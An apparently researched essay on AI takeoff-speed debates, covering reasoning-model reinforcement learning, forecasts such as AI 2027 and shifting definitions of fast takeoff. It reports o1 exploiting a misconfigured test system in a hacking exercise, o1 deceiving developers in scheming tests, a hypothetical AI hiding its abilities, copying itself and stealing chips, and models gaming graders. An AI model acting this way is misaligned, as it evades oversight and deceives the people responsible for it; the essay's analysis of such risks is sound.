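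Byrnes's hardware estimate also supports the idea that language models will find the next paradigm. If one graphics card is enough to train a brain-like AI, AI agents could test a great many candidate algorithms with little hardware. But they would learn little from most results, because a learning algorithm that fails might be wrong or might lack only one part, whereas Lean rejects a false step in a proof immediately. Byrnes himself expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished. Still, the idea is much more plausible than it was when he dismissed it.

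The proof is also relevant to how capable language models can become. Before it appeared, Byrnes (2026) argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that imitation contributed far more than reinforcement learning, comparing the two to Mount Everest and an elephant. In the comments, he said that mathematicians could absorb recent AI results much as one learns a stranger's name, because the results fitted into existing concepts. AlphaZero, he said, had gone beyond centuries of human ideas about chess and Go in 72-hour training runs.

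That description seems to fit the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which human experts have explained, but it doesn't yet fit the full proof. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that the full proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a famous move by AlphaGo against Lee Sedol. Byrnes had instead compared language models to the weaker Go programs that came before AlphaGo.

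If the ceiling means existing human knowledge, AI has exceeded it, since nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes could say that the ceiling is existing human concepts. It is unclear whether the proof contains new concepts, because a proof can be unreadable due to its length as well as its unfamiliar ideas.

Byrnes's prediction about large projects has held up better. He wrote in 2025 that language models would never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. One commenter called this an insane standard for AGI, since hardly any human could meet it. Byrnes explained that he meant it as an example of something AI obviously couldn't do, for people who took high exam scores as a sign of superintelligence, and not as a definition of AGI. The Riemann proof isn't a counterexample, because a mathematician steered the work.

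In mid-2026 he still believed that humans can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He found it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions. He was confident that language models would never invent technology centuries ahead of ours and settle the galaxy, and he leaned toward thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis falls far short of either, so he can accept it without giving up his view. But such a proof was less likely if language models are as limited as he believes, so it should lower confidence in the view that they are a detour, though by less than if Claude had worked alone.

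## Reasoning models as a return toward abrupt takeoff

Byrnes thinks language models owe nearly all of their power to imitation. If so, they are a poor example of the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind, which pursues results and learns from them, as AlphaZero did. But developers have since added much more learning from results. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI (2024) credited this ability to "large-scale reinforcement learning". Some proponents saw in reasoning models the goal-directed learner they had always discussed.

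The idea of combining the two methods predates o1. Reinforcement learning had already worked in games such as Go and StarCraft, but according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, it was unclear whether it would work for mathematical reasoning, which seems to need broad knowledge and some creativity. Attempts to give language models a tree search like AlphaGo's had brought only modest gains, and the method that worked was simpler.

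### How the training works

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a checkable result, whatever steps it took. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, uses the common name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". OpenAI kept o1's recipe secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published the one for its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. One round goes roughly like this:

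1. The developers give the model a problem whose answer they know, or a programming task with automatic tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, say sixteen. They differ because the software picks each word fragment partly at random.
3. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Gradient descent makes the fragments in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.
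5. The changed model starts again on new problems.

In DeepSeek's version, the size of the push depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group:

*A* = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If four of the sixteen attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A lone success would get +3.87. If all sixteen fail, their rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

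The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this training can help. If each attempt has a 1-in-20 chance of success, a group of sixteen attempts contains at least one success 56% of the time, but if the chance is 1 in 1,000, that falls to 1.6%. Pretraining on human text makes the model good enough that some of its attempts succeed.

Only the final answer affects the reward, so training reinforces bad arguments that end in the right number along with good ones. One commenter in early 2025 noted that o1 had found the right answers to Putnam problems but given wrong proofs on nearly every question. But rewarding only the answer also lets the model keep a method that no person would have used.

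### What proponents made of o1

Abram Demski, who had worked at MIRI, objected to this training on safety grounds in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024). He thought that when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, the visible reasoning was, in a weak sense, how it reached its answer. Training like o1's rewards any pattern that improves answers, which could include a private language the model uses to prompt itself. He also thought that relying more on reinforcement learning brought back an old danger, because developers would again have to specify exactly what they wanted.

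In the comments, Demski compared two extremes of training. Training on human feedback gives a model frequent guidance and little reason to seek power as a means to its goals. Training on chess gives it only the result of the game as feedback, and plenty of reason to pursue intermediate goals. Demski thought o1 was a move toward the chess extreme. A commenter replied that AIs trained on very rare rewards would lose out to those with more frequent feedback. Demski also said that progress in language models favored Christiano over Yudkowsky in some of their debates, so his alarm about o1 didn't come with a renewed belief in abrupt takeoff.

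In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares used o1 to argue that training for success makes AIs behave as though they want things. OpenAI had tested the model on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a computer to retrieve a secret file. In one, the target server had failed to start. o1 looked for another way in, found a part of the test system left open by mistake, and started the server with a command that handed over the file. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the book's online supplement, stresses that o1 had been trained to solve generic puzzles, not to hack. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "driven" behavior comes automatically.

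Training plausibly explains this persistence, since the model gets no reward when it gives up. But cipher, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, points out that the prompt told o1 to hack a computer, so only the workaround was o1's own. Experienced hackers also write about such workarounds online, so o1 might have learned it by imitation.

A similar dispute followed safety tests by the research group Apollo. Mowshowitz (2024), in *GPT-o1*, wrote that o1's deceptive behavior in those tests showed that "Yudkowsky-style alignment problems are here, and inevitable". One commenter objected that o1 had deceived fictional developers in a role-play while pursuing a goal the testers had given it. Mowshowitz answered that a model will scheme whenever scheming serves its actual goal, whether or not that goal came from a user. The tests are good evidence that o1 could scheme, but not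 that it would form hostile goals by itself.

Neither case is much evidence about takeoff speed. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that reasoning models have crossed a decisive threshold. They write that recent advances in mathematics and chess haven't been enough to get AIs "all the way", and suggest long-term memory and continuous learning as possible missing pieces. A person can also become more worried about reinforcement learning while expecting slower progress. The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* records that Mowshowitz did both in 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.

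### Gwern's comparison with AlphaGo

The writer Gwern Branwen connected reasoning models to takeoff more directly in January 2025. He thought most people had missed the main use of a model like o1, which was to produce training data for its successor. Whenever o1 reaches a right answer, its developers can cut the dead ends from the transcript and train the next model on the rest. The next model then quickly finds answers that took o1 a long search, and it can use its own long searches to solve harder problems.

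AlphaGo's successors had improved in a similar way. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on wins and losses, rose throughout training. Gwern suggested that people at OpenAI were so excited because watching the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 and then o3 was like watching those Elo curves: "it just keeps going up… and up… and up…". He wrote that they might feel they had passed the last "threshold of criticality" and that o4 or o5 could automate the rest of AI research.

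This was a guess about what OpenAI's staff believed. Gwern later added that he didn't think OpenAI had reached AGI or was about to. He said that until the models transferred their skills to very different subjects, the training might be "one weird trick" that raised test scores once and then left progress at its normal pace.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes a similar range of possible outcomes if companies use extra thinking time during training, from a revival of ordinary scaling to a form of recursive self-improvement. In the latter, a model thinks for a long time to get better answers (amplification), its successor learns to produce those answers quickly (distillation), and the cycle repeats. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each cycle adds to the next, which plays a role similar to *r* in the earlier example of improvements that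 lead to further improvements.

In Gwern's account, one company could also pull ahead without outsiders noticing. Serving a large model to customers uses chips that could instead train its successor, so a company might keep its best model private and release only a smaller model trained to copy it. Outsiders would see as little of the intermediate stages as Go players saw of a half-trained AlphaZero. One reply was that rivals could train on the released model's answers, hire away its makers or steal the method. Gwern himself noted that DeepSeek was selling access to R1 at about a twentieth of o1's price.

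Readers also asked where the feedback would come from. The rules of Go determine who has won, but no rules determine whether an essay or a business plan is good. If another model does the grading, the learner may stop improving once its work is better than the grader can recognize, or it may learn to get high grades for bad work.

### What each gain costs

Reinforcement learning on outcomes also yields very little information per attempt. In pretraining, 10,000 word fragments give a model 10,000 separate predictions to correct. An attempt at a hard problem can easily run to 10,000 fragments, and at the end the checker reports only right or wrong. If the chance of success is *p*, that report carries on average

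−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

This is at most one bit, when *p* is one half. At one success in a thousand attempts, it is about 0.011 bits. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's description of its training as "highly data-efficient". That can also be true, because a developer can reuse a modest number of problems for a great many attempts. The attempts use large amounts of computing power.

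Sparse feedback suggests that tasks lasting weeks will be inefficient to train on directly, since each one would give a single signal of success or failure after an enormous amount of work. Learning is still possible under these conditions. People learn difficult professions from rare successes and failures, presumably because they also learn a great deal in between.

The published results show the same steep increase in the computing power needed for each gain. According to *Scaling inference*, o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power it used to think, so going from 10 units to 100 raised accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. OpenAI's chart for training showed a similar pattern.

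o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. On OpenAI's charts, this was worth about as much as letting o1 think for three times as long. o3 in turn needed about three times as many word fragments to match GPT-5 on tests of programming and science. If tenfold training is worth roughly a √10-fold (3.2-fold) increase in thinking, then matching a hundredfold increase in thinking takes 10,000 times as much training. The board game Hex was much kinder to AI developers. The researcher Andy Jones found in 2021 that ten times as much training there could replace about fifteen times as much search.

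This comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed other things between o1, o3 and GPT-5. But it weakens the analogy with AlphaGo, whose performance could improve so far partly because training on games took comparatively little compute.

It also supports an argument in *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, which proposes testing for dangerous abilities by giving an older, already tested model a hundred times the thinking time planned for its successor. By the estimate above, this could preview the effects of about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. But it wouldn't preview the effects of a new algorithm, and Gwern warned that longer searches soon stop helping if the model can't identify where to search.

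In October 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues published a more controlled study, which used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time to compare versions of this training. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. The early part of a run predicted the later part well, even for a run of 100,000 chip-hours, so developers can often see where a given method is heading.

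Progress can be fast for a while despite steep costs if companies start out spending very little. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* reports that the step from DeepSeek's base model to R1 cost an estimated $294,000, compared with about $5 million for the base model's final training run. DeepSeek could therefore have increased its spending on reinforcement learning seventeenfold without quite doubling the total. A further tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by more than five. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they show why the first few years of a new training method can be unusually fast. This pattern is a small version of Yudkowsky's old argument that unused hardware would make progress abrupt once somebody found the right method.

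### New abilities or better use of old ones

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a model that makes sixteen attempts at a problem and learns from the best one. They say such training can lead AIs to "think thoughts no human could think". A reader asked how that followed. If a model can only repeat the kinds of things people say, reinforcing its best attempt seems to leave it doing the same.

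Researchers have tested a version of this question by giving models many tries at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 90% but lowers the other to zero. On a single try, its average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 tries, the untrained model has a more than 99% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model never solves the second. Training has made the model far more useful but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

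Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported this pattern in April 2025. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one try but worse when given dozens or hundreds. The base models could already produce most of the solutions that the trained models found. A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported an exception. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model never solved in any number of tries. It improved most on the tasks where the base model had been weakest.

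Both results can be right. Short training mostly selects among a model's existing behaviors. In longer training, each round builds on the behaviors that the last round strengthened, so the model can reach combinations that were extremely rare at first. These experiments can't determine how far this can go in much larger models.

The distinction also matters less for takeoff than it seems. If a project takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the project about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. So a model that only became more reliable at things it could already do would seem to have suddenly acquired a new ability.

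### Where answers can't be checked

Byrnes accepts that training like o1's uses a real form of selection. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he describes it as training on problems with known answers in the hope that good reasoning will carry over to problems without them. This worked to some extent for science and mathematics. He had also heard, but wasn't sure, that the models got no better at writing poetry and perhaps got a little worse.

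Byrnes thought training that needs an answer key fell short of open-ended learning, partly because it is still tied to what people already know. He didn't rule out Gwern's suggestion that OpenAI's unreleased models might be developing the full loop of generation, selection and accumulation, but he wrote in the comments that he didn't believe o1 or R1 would lead there. Still, *Foom & Doom 2*, his companion essay on alignment, argues that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning and that many reasons for optimism about language models have been getting weaker.

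*A Bear Case* makes the firmer prediction that reinforcement learning on language models won't meaningfully generalize beyond subjects where answers are easy to check. AI graders and longer chains of thought might bring a benefit of fixed size, but not runaway self-improvement in "soft" subjects. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 doesn't refute this, because Lean could check every step.

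But a fast takeoff might not require skill in subjects where answers are hard to check. Much of AI research can be checked, since researchers can measure whether a program runs faster or a new training method lowers error. One reader of Gwern's comment argued that an AI superhuman only at mathematics, programming and robotics could be used to build more computing power, which could then be used on the harder subjects. The obstacles would be slow, expensive experiments and the judgment needed to choose among them. So a limit to checkable subjects offers less protection against a fast takeoff than it may seem to, although it makes an overnight one less likely.

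### Fast, incremental and shared

Reasoning models spread quickly. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1. Willison (2025) also lists reasoning models from Google, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese Qwen team. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, most new language models reasoned step by step without being told to by the end of 2025.

Rivals needed only months to reproduce the central idea, even though it was powerful, which counts against localization. Hanson had expected useful innovations to spread in much this way. Secret models may have given some companies a larger lead than the public could see, but a lead of months is far short of one project outrunning the rest of the world combined.

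The evidence on discontinuity is more mixed. o1 is probably the best candidate so far for the kink that Shulman said would favor Yudkowsky's view, since one change in training greatly improved mathematics performance in a single release. But Shulman was looking for a discovery with far more impact than the transformer, and the later gains came from repeatedly increasing the amount of training.

Soares's 2018 scenario also partly fits, since the new training had a steeper learning curve than pretraining alone. But the new training didn't take a model past all of human knowledge in an afternoon, and it needed an existing language model to start from.

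Yudkowsky loosely forecast that AI would advance in jumps, which others would then imitate. That was consistent with what happened but too vague to predict much of it. Christiano's forecast did better, because he had expected competing companies to build slightly worse versions of each important system first. Proponents deserve more credit for their claim that developers who wanted capable AI would end up training it to achieve results. That claim was about the kind of mind companies would build, and it can be right whether takeoff is fast or slow.

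## How the meaning of fast takeoff moved from days to years

Whether a forecast counts as a fast takeoff depends on the start and end points its author chooses. In 2014 the term could mean a process lasting minutes or days. By late 2026 many people used it for one lasting about a year, in which large numbers of AI workers take over a company's research. Some people had changed their forecasts, but others had applied the old term to a different process.

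### Hours or days

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. The speed matters because it limits how people can respond, since a government might have time to pass a law during a moderate takeoff but hardly during a fast one.

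Yudkowsky's early scenarios count as fast takeoff. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critical essay, describes his "foom" as a rise from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilization in days or hours. His 2021 remark that everybody would fall over dead "in 3 seconds" refers only to how long the catastrophe takes once an AI is ready to cause it. He didn't say how long the AI would need to get ready.

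The self-rewriting AI discussed in 2008 is easiest to imagine as a program whose intelligence is in its code. A language model's ability is mostly in its parameters, so improving it a great deal usually requires finding a better training method and then training a new model.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses this to estimate how long one round of self-improvement would take. Its author, writing after GPT-4 came out, estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips. An AI that seized all of them could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. The author guessed that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and that each further level takes ten times as many. At the high end of that range, the first level above human would take ten days. At the low end, the first two levels would take just over a day in total, and the third would take another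 ten days.

Companies have bought far more chips since then, so the same training runs would now be shorter. The estimate also assumes no large gain in efficiency. The author considered such a gain unlikely because evolution and human researchers had both arrived at neural networks. Still, the estimate shows why a takeoff that depends on retraining large models would be hard to complete in an afternoon. An AI could also speed up research without retraining, by working faster than people and running as many copies at once. The newer scenarios came to be based on this possibility.

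### AI workers in a company's research department

Yudkowsky had already described something in between when he debated Christiano in 2021. In one scenario, DeepMind uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments, tentatively helping to build smaller AIs. The company then applies the next generation to itself, gets a substantially better AI, and gives it ten times as much computing power. The AI eventually notices that it should hide its abilities, builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, and steals chips to improve it. The scenario includes several generations of AI and a serious debate among the staff, so it presumably takes longer than a few hours. Yudkowsky warned readers not to treat it as essential to his view.

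In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, modeled takeoff as the gradual automation of cognitive work. He measured it from the point when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could do all of them, and his median estimate was about three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that automation shortens the early stages only slightly but the late stages a great deal, because by then AIs are doing most of the work. This acceleration doesn't require anyone to discover a single key insight.

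*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned the handover into a detailed story about one leading company. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) supplied the numbers, measuring takeoff from the arrival of a "superhuman coder". A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 of these agents for every human researcher it employs, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

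Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because researchers must still choose experiments and wait for results. Even five may be too high, because if coding took half of the time and nothing else changed, research would go only about twice as fast. Research would speed up fivefold only if coding had been most of the work or if companies rearranged their research around much faster coding.

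For each step after that, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans would need on their own, without extra computing power for training:

- *From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher:* about 4 years, with a 15% chance that the first such coder is already good enough.
- *From there to superintelligent AI researcher:* 19 years.
- *From there to superintelligence in every field:* 95 years.

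AI makes progress 5 times as fast at the start, 25 times at the second milestone, 250 times at the third and 2,000 times at the end. Consider the 19-year step. At 25 times the human pace it would take nine months, and at 250 times it would take four weeks. If the pace rises by the same percentage with each year's worth of progress, the step takes

(19 ÷ ln 10) × (1/25 − 1/250) ≈ 0.3 years,

or about three and a half months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median dates for the two milestones are four months apart.

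The forecast fits 118 years of human research into 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028. Its 80% interval for superintelligence is very wide, running from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The one-year figure is therefore much less certain than the detailed scenario makes it seem.

Fast-takeoff proponents focused on software because each round of improvement takes much less time than it does with new chips. People call the result of these rapid improvements a software-driven intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues more broadly that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months.

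In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

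### The definitions compared

| Author | Date | Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Duration | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2014 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries | Any effort to improve AI, increasingly by the AI itself |
| Yudkowsky, as *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes him | From 2008 | Ability of one human | Ability of a civilization | Days or hours | One AI redesigns itself |
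| Davidson | 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | About 3 years | More computing power, with AI doing a growing share of research |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence in every field | About 1 year | Many AI workers improve a company's software |
| Forethought | 2025 | AI can replace human researchers | Decades' worth of progress | Years or months | AI does the research |
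| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Under a year if both arrive in 2027 | Automated AI research |

*AI 2027*, Davidson and Christiano all describe takeoffs that are moderate by Bostrom's categories. Christiano's 2018 essay, quoted in a comment under *Heretical thoughts on AI*, put the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI at "years rather than months or decades". Much of the current dispute is therefore about where takeoff will fall within the moderate category.

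The durations in the table don't form a trend, because they cover different parts of AI development. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2026, becomes a superhuman coder at the start of 2028 and can do all cognitive tasks at the end of that year. Davidson measures from the 20% mark, so his takeoff lasts three years. Measured from the superhuman coder, it lasts one year.

### Slow by output, fast by the calendar

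Christiano's output test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. It can give a different result from any of these clocks. In a hypothetical forecast, AI spreads through the economy from 2030 and world output grows 19% a year, doubling by the start of 2034. That month, one company's AI goes from human level to superintelligence in five days. Output then doubles again within a year.

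This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling came first, but fast by Bostrom's definition, because AI went from human level to superintelligence in days.

The scenario in *AI 2027*, by contrast, could be a takeoff that Bostrom would call moderate but that would count as abrupt on Christiano's test. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled during 2028, the takeoff would count as gradual on that test only if output had also doubled between the start of 2024 and the start of 2028. With growth of about 3% a year from 2024 to 2026, output would have to grow by 83% in 2027.

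### The complaint about "slow takeoff"

Christiano himself thought "slow" was misleading. The blogger Raemon complained more strongly in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024). People were using "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one, but Raemon had long assumed it meant one that took more calendar time. Raemon weakly expected smooth takeoffs to be quicker on average, because AI would help build better AI from early on. In a sharp takeoff, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end.

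Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and assume they had plenty of time. He proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. He also accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" but didn't expect people to keep using words with so many syllables.

Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with two curves on one graph, where the "slow" curve is higher at every moment. That is true if both curves reach superintelligence on the same date, which Christiano assumed and Yudkowsky rejected. A commenter on Raemon's post defended the ordinary meaning, since "fast" can describe how steep a curve is. For example, AI ability might climb steadily from 1 to 1,000 between 2026 and 2032, or stay at 1 until the last week of 2032 and then jump to 1,000. The steady climb is ahead for six years, but the jump is far steeper. Both can reasonably be called "faster", so the word is of little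 use unless the speaker says which meaning they intend.

Readers can also misunderstand whether "takeoff" refers to economic output or to AI's abilities. One participant in the discussion under *Heretical thoughts on AI* had assumed it meant growth in AI's abilities around and beyond human level. After learning that Christiano's definition was about economic output, the participant wondered whether there was any term for growth in abilities. Writers can avoid most of these misunderstandings by stating the quantity and the unit of time, as in "from human-level to superhuman research in months".

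### Who moved

The typical fast-takeoff scenario has become longer. Byrnes allows up to two years, *AI 2027* takes about one, and Mowshowitz said in 2023 that a few years would be sharp enough. But this is mostly because different people are writing the scenarios. Yudkowsky has admitted that AI stayed near human level for longer than he had pictured, which lengthens the period before takeoff, but he hasn't replaced his figure of hours or days for takeoff itself.

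Christiano's change is easier to document. In November 2026, just after joining the board of OpenAI's foundation, he gave three lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened them by calling the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". By takeover he meant that AIs pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. In a podcast interview that month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of takeover over the same year closer to 10% than to 1%.

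These figures sound like a conversion to Yudkowsky's view, but they fit Christiano's own 2021 sketch surprisingly well. In it, AI doubles research productivity, and the next two doublings take about six months and three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

Real progress would hit some limit before the series ended, but Christiano already pictured something extreme arriving a year after the first doubling. Lifland and colleagues infer from an outside evaluation that AI now makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to where his sketch begins. So he has mainly changed his mind about the date of takeoff, and much less about its shape. The part of his old view most in doubt is the economic one, that the world would be visibly transformed before incredibly powerful AI arrived.

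Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, also shortened his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027, because automated research would fit so much progress into a single year.

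Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about a "software-only singularity". This is a feedback loop in which AIs use a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data more and more efficiently, so that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

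Both men thought that their probabilities weren't hugely different, and that even Erdil's figure justified serious preparation. That seems right for planning, but their medians still imply very different futures. Erdil's median is also compatible with a fast takeoff later, because a forecast of when AI will automate everything doesn't determine how long the final stage will last.

Others question the last step in the November forecasts, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that excels at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but points out that this isn't evidence about how quickly that step would happen. It might require data from fields outside AI, which takes time to collect however good the researcher is.

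ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much this could matter. The post adapts the AI Futures Project's model to distinguish two kinds of research judgment. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large one, which AIs can practice because they can check the answer. The other is knowing whether a good score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. In ronbodkin's main case, AI improves at this by 0.5 standard deviations for each year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace, and AI that beats top experts arrives in February 2029. If AI improves at 3 standard deviations instead, the date is June 2027. The slower figure is an assumption rather than a measurement, so this doesn't refute the earlier date, but one hard-to-measure skill is enough to move it by 20 months.

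### Revised forecasts and changed definitions

The AI Futures Project has changed its mind repeatedly and in public:

- *April 2025:* *AI 2027* took 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, although its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. They added a note about this in November 2025 because readers had misunderstood.
- *December 2025:* AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, in large part because its authors now expected less speedup from AI before that point.
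- *February 2026:* Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff in the scenario would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.
- *April 2026:* In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
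- *August 2026:* Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts only slightly.
- *November 2026:* The group returned to 2027. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as it now seemed to have done.

This lets readers score the predictions. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the forecasters should get credit for the original scenario but lose some of it for the December 2025 revision, which moved away from the right answer.

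A changed definition can improve a forecaster's record even if nobody announces the change. The end point is the easiest thing to change. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland defined superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human professional, at every cognitive task, is twice as large as that person's lead over the median professional. The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues is for AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. An AI that only just beat the experts would fulfill the 2026 forecast without meeting the 2025 definition. Lifland and colleagues state clearly which milestone they mean, but Tadepalli summarizes their forecast as "superintelligence in 2027", and a reader who sees only that phrase could wrongly credit *AI 2027* with a success.

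In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events people may mean when they talk about timelines, from the first AI with some particular ability to the death of every human. He urges precision, yet he uses "superintelligence" both for AI that can automate AI research and for AI that can do all digital work. If the first arrived years before the second, a forecast of "superintelligence" could be accurate or off by several years, depending on which he meant.

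The meaning of "foom" has changed in a similar way. Noah Smith used the word in September 2026 to introduce Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a skeptical essay about self-improvement. He treated "foom" and "fast takeoff" as names for what happens when AI gets better at improving itself, without specifying that this takes hours or days or happens within a single program. If thousands of AI workers in large data centers produced superintelligence over 18 months, many people would call it foom. Yudkowsky would then deserve credit for expecting AI to speed up its own development, but not for the timescale in his early scenarios or for thinking that little hardware would be enough.

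Gradualists can also benefit from a changed definition. Christiano's 2018 forecast was about world output, and the four-year doubling he expected hasn't happened yet. Some people conclude that the slow-takeoff view was right because chatbots improved over several years, but smooth improvement in chatbots is a different prediction and much easier to get right.

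## Whether the case for danger needs an abrupt takeoff

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would kill everyone even if AI improved gradually all the way to that level. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call rapid self-improvement "decently likely" but say their argument only needs AIs to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. On another page, *What if AI is developed only slowly*, they say they are predicting endpoints and not pathways. AI might become truly dangerous within six months, or the field might stall for six years until somebody has an insight that takes another six years to mature. In either case, they argue, AI keeps improving afterward, and people can't improve themselves indefinitely to keep up.

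If they are right, gradual progress in language models may be some evidence about takeoff but very little about the danger. Both used to expect an abrupt takeoff, so this conclusion would be convenient for them, and it is worth checking which steps of their argument don't depend on speed.

### Before and after

The book's central argument divides AI development into two periods. Before a certain point, AI can't kill everyone and can't stop its developers from changing its goals. After that point, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so it must never try. Developers can learn from mistakes only in the earlier period, but their methods have to work the first time in the later one.

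This matters only if something relevant changes at the dividing line. The most important change is in incentives, because a hostile AI has reason to behave well only while an attack would fail. One commenter compared this to a satellite that runs substantially different code in "test mode" and "launch mode". If engineers could test it only in test mode and launch it only in launch mode, they would have little idea what it would do in space.

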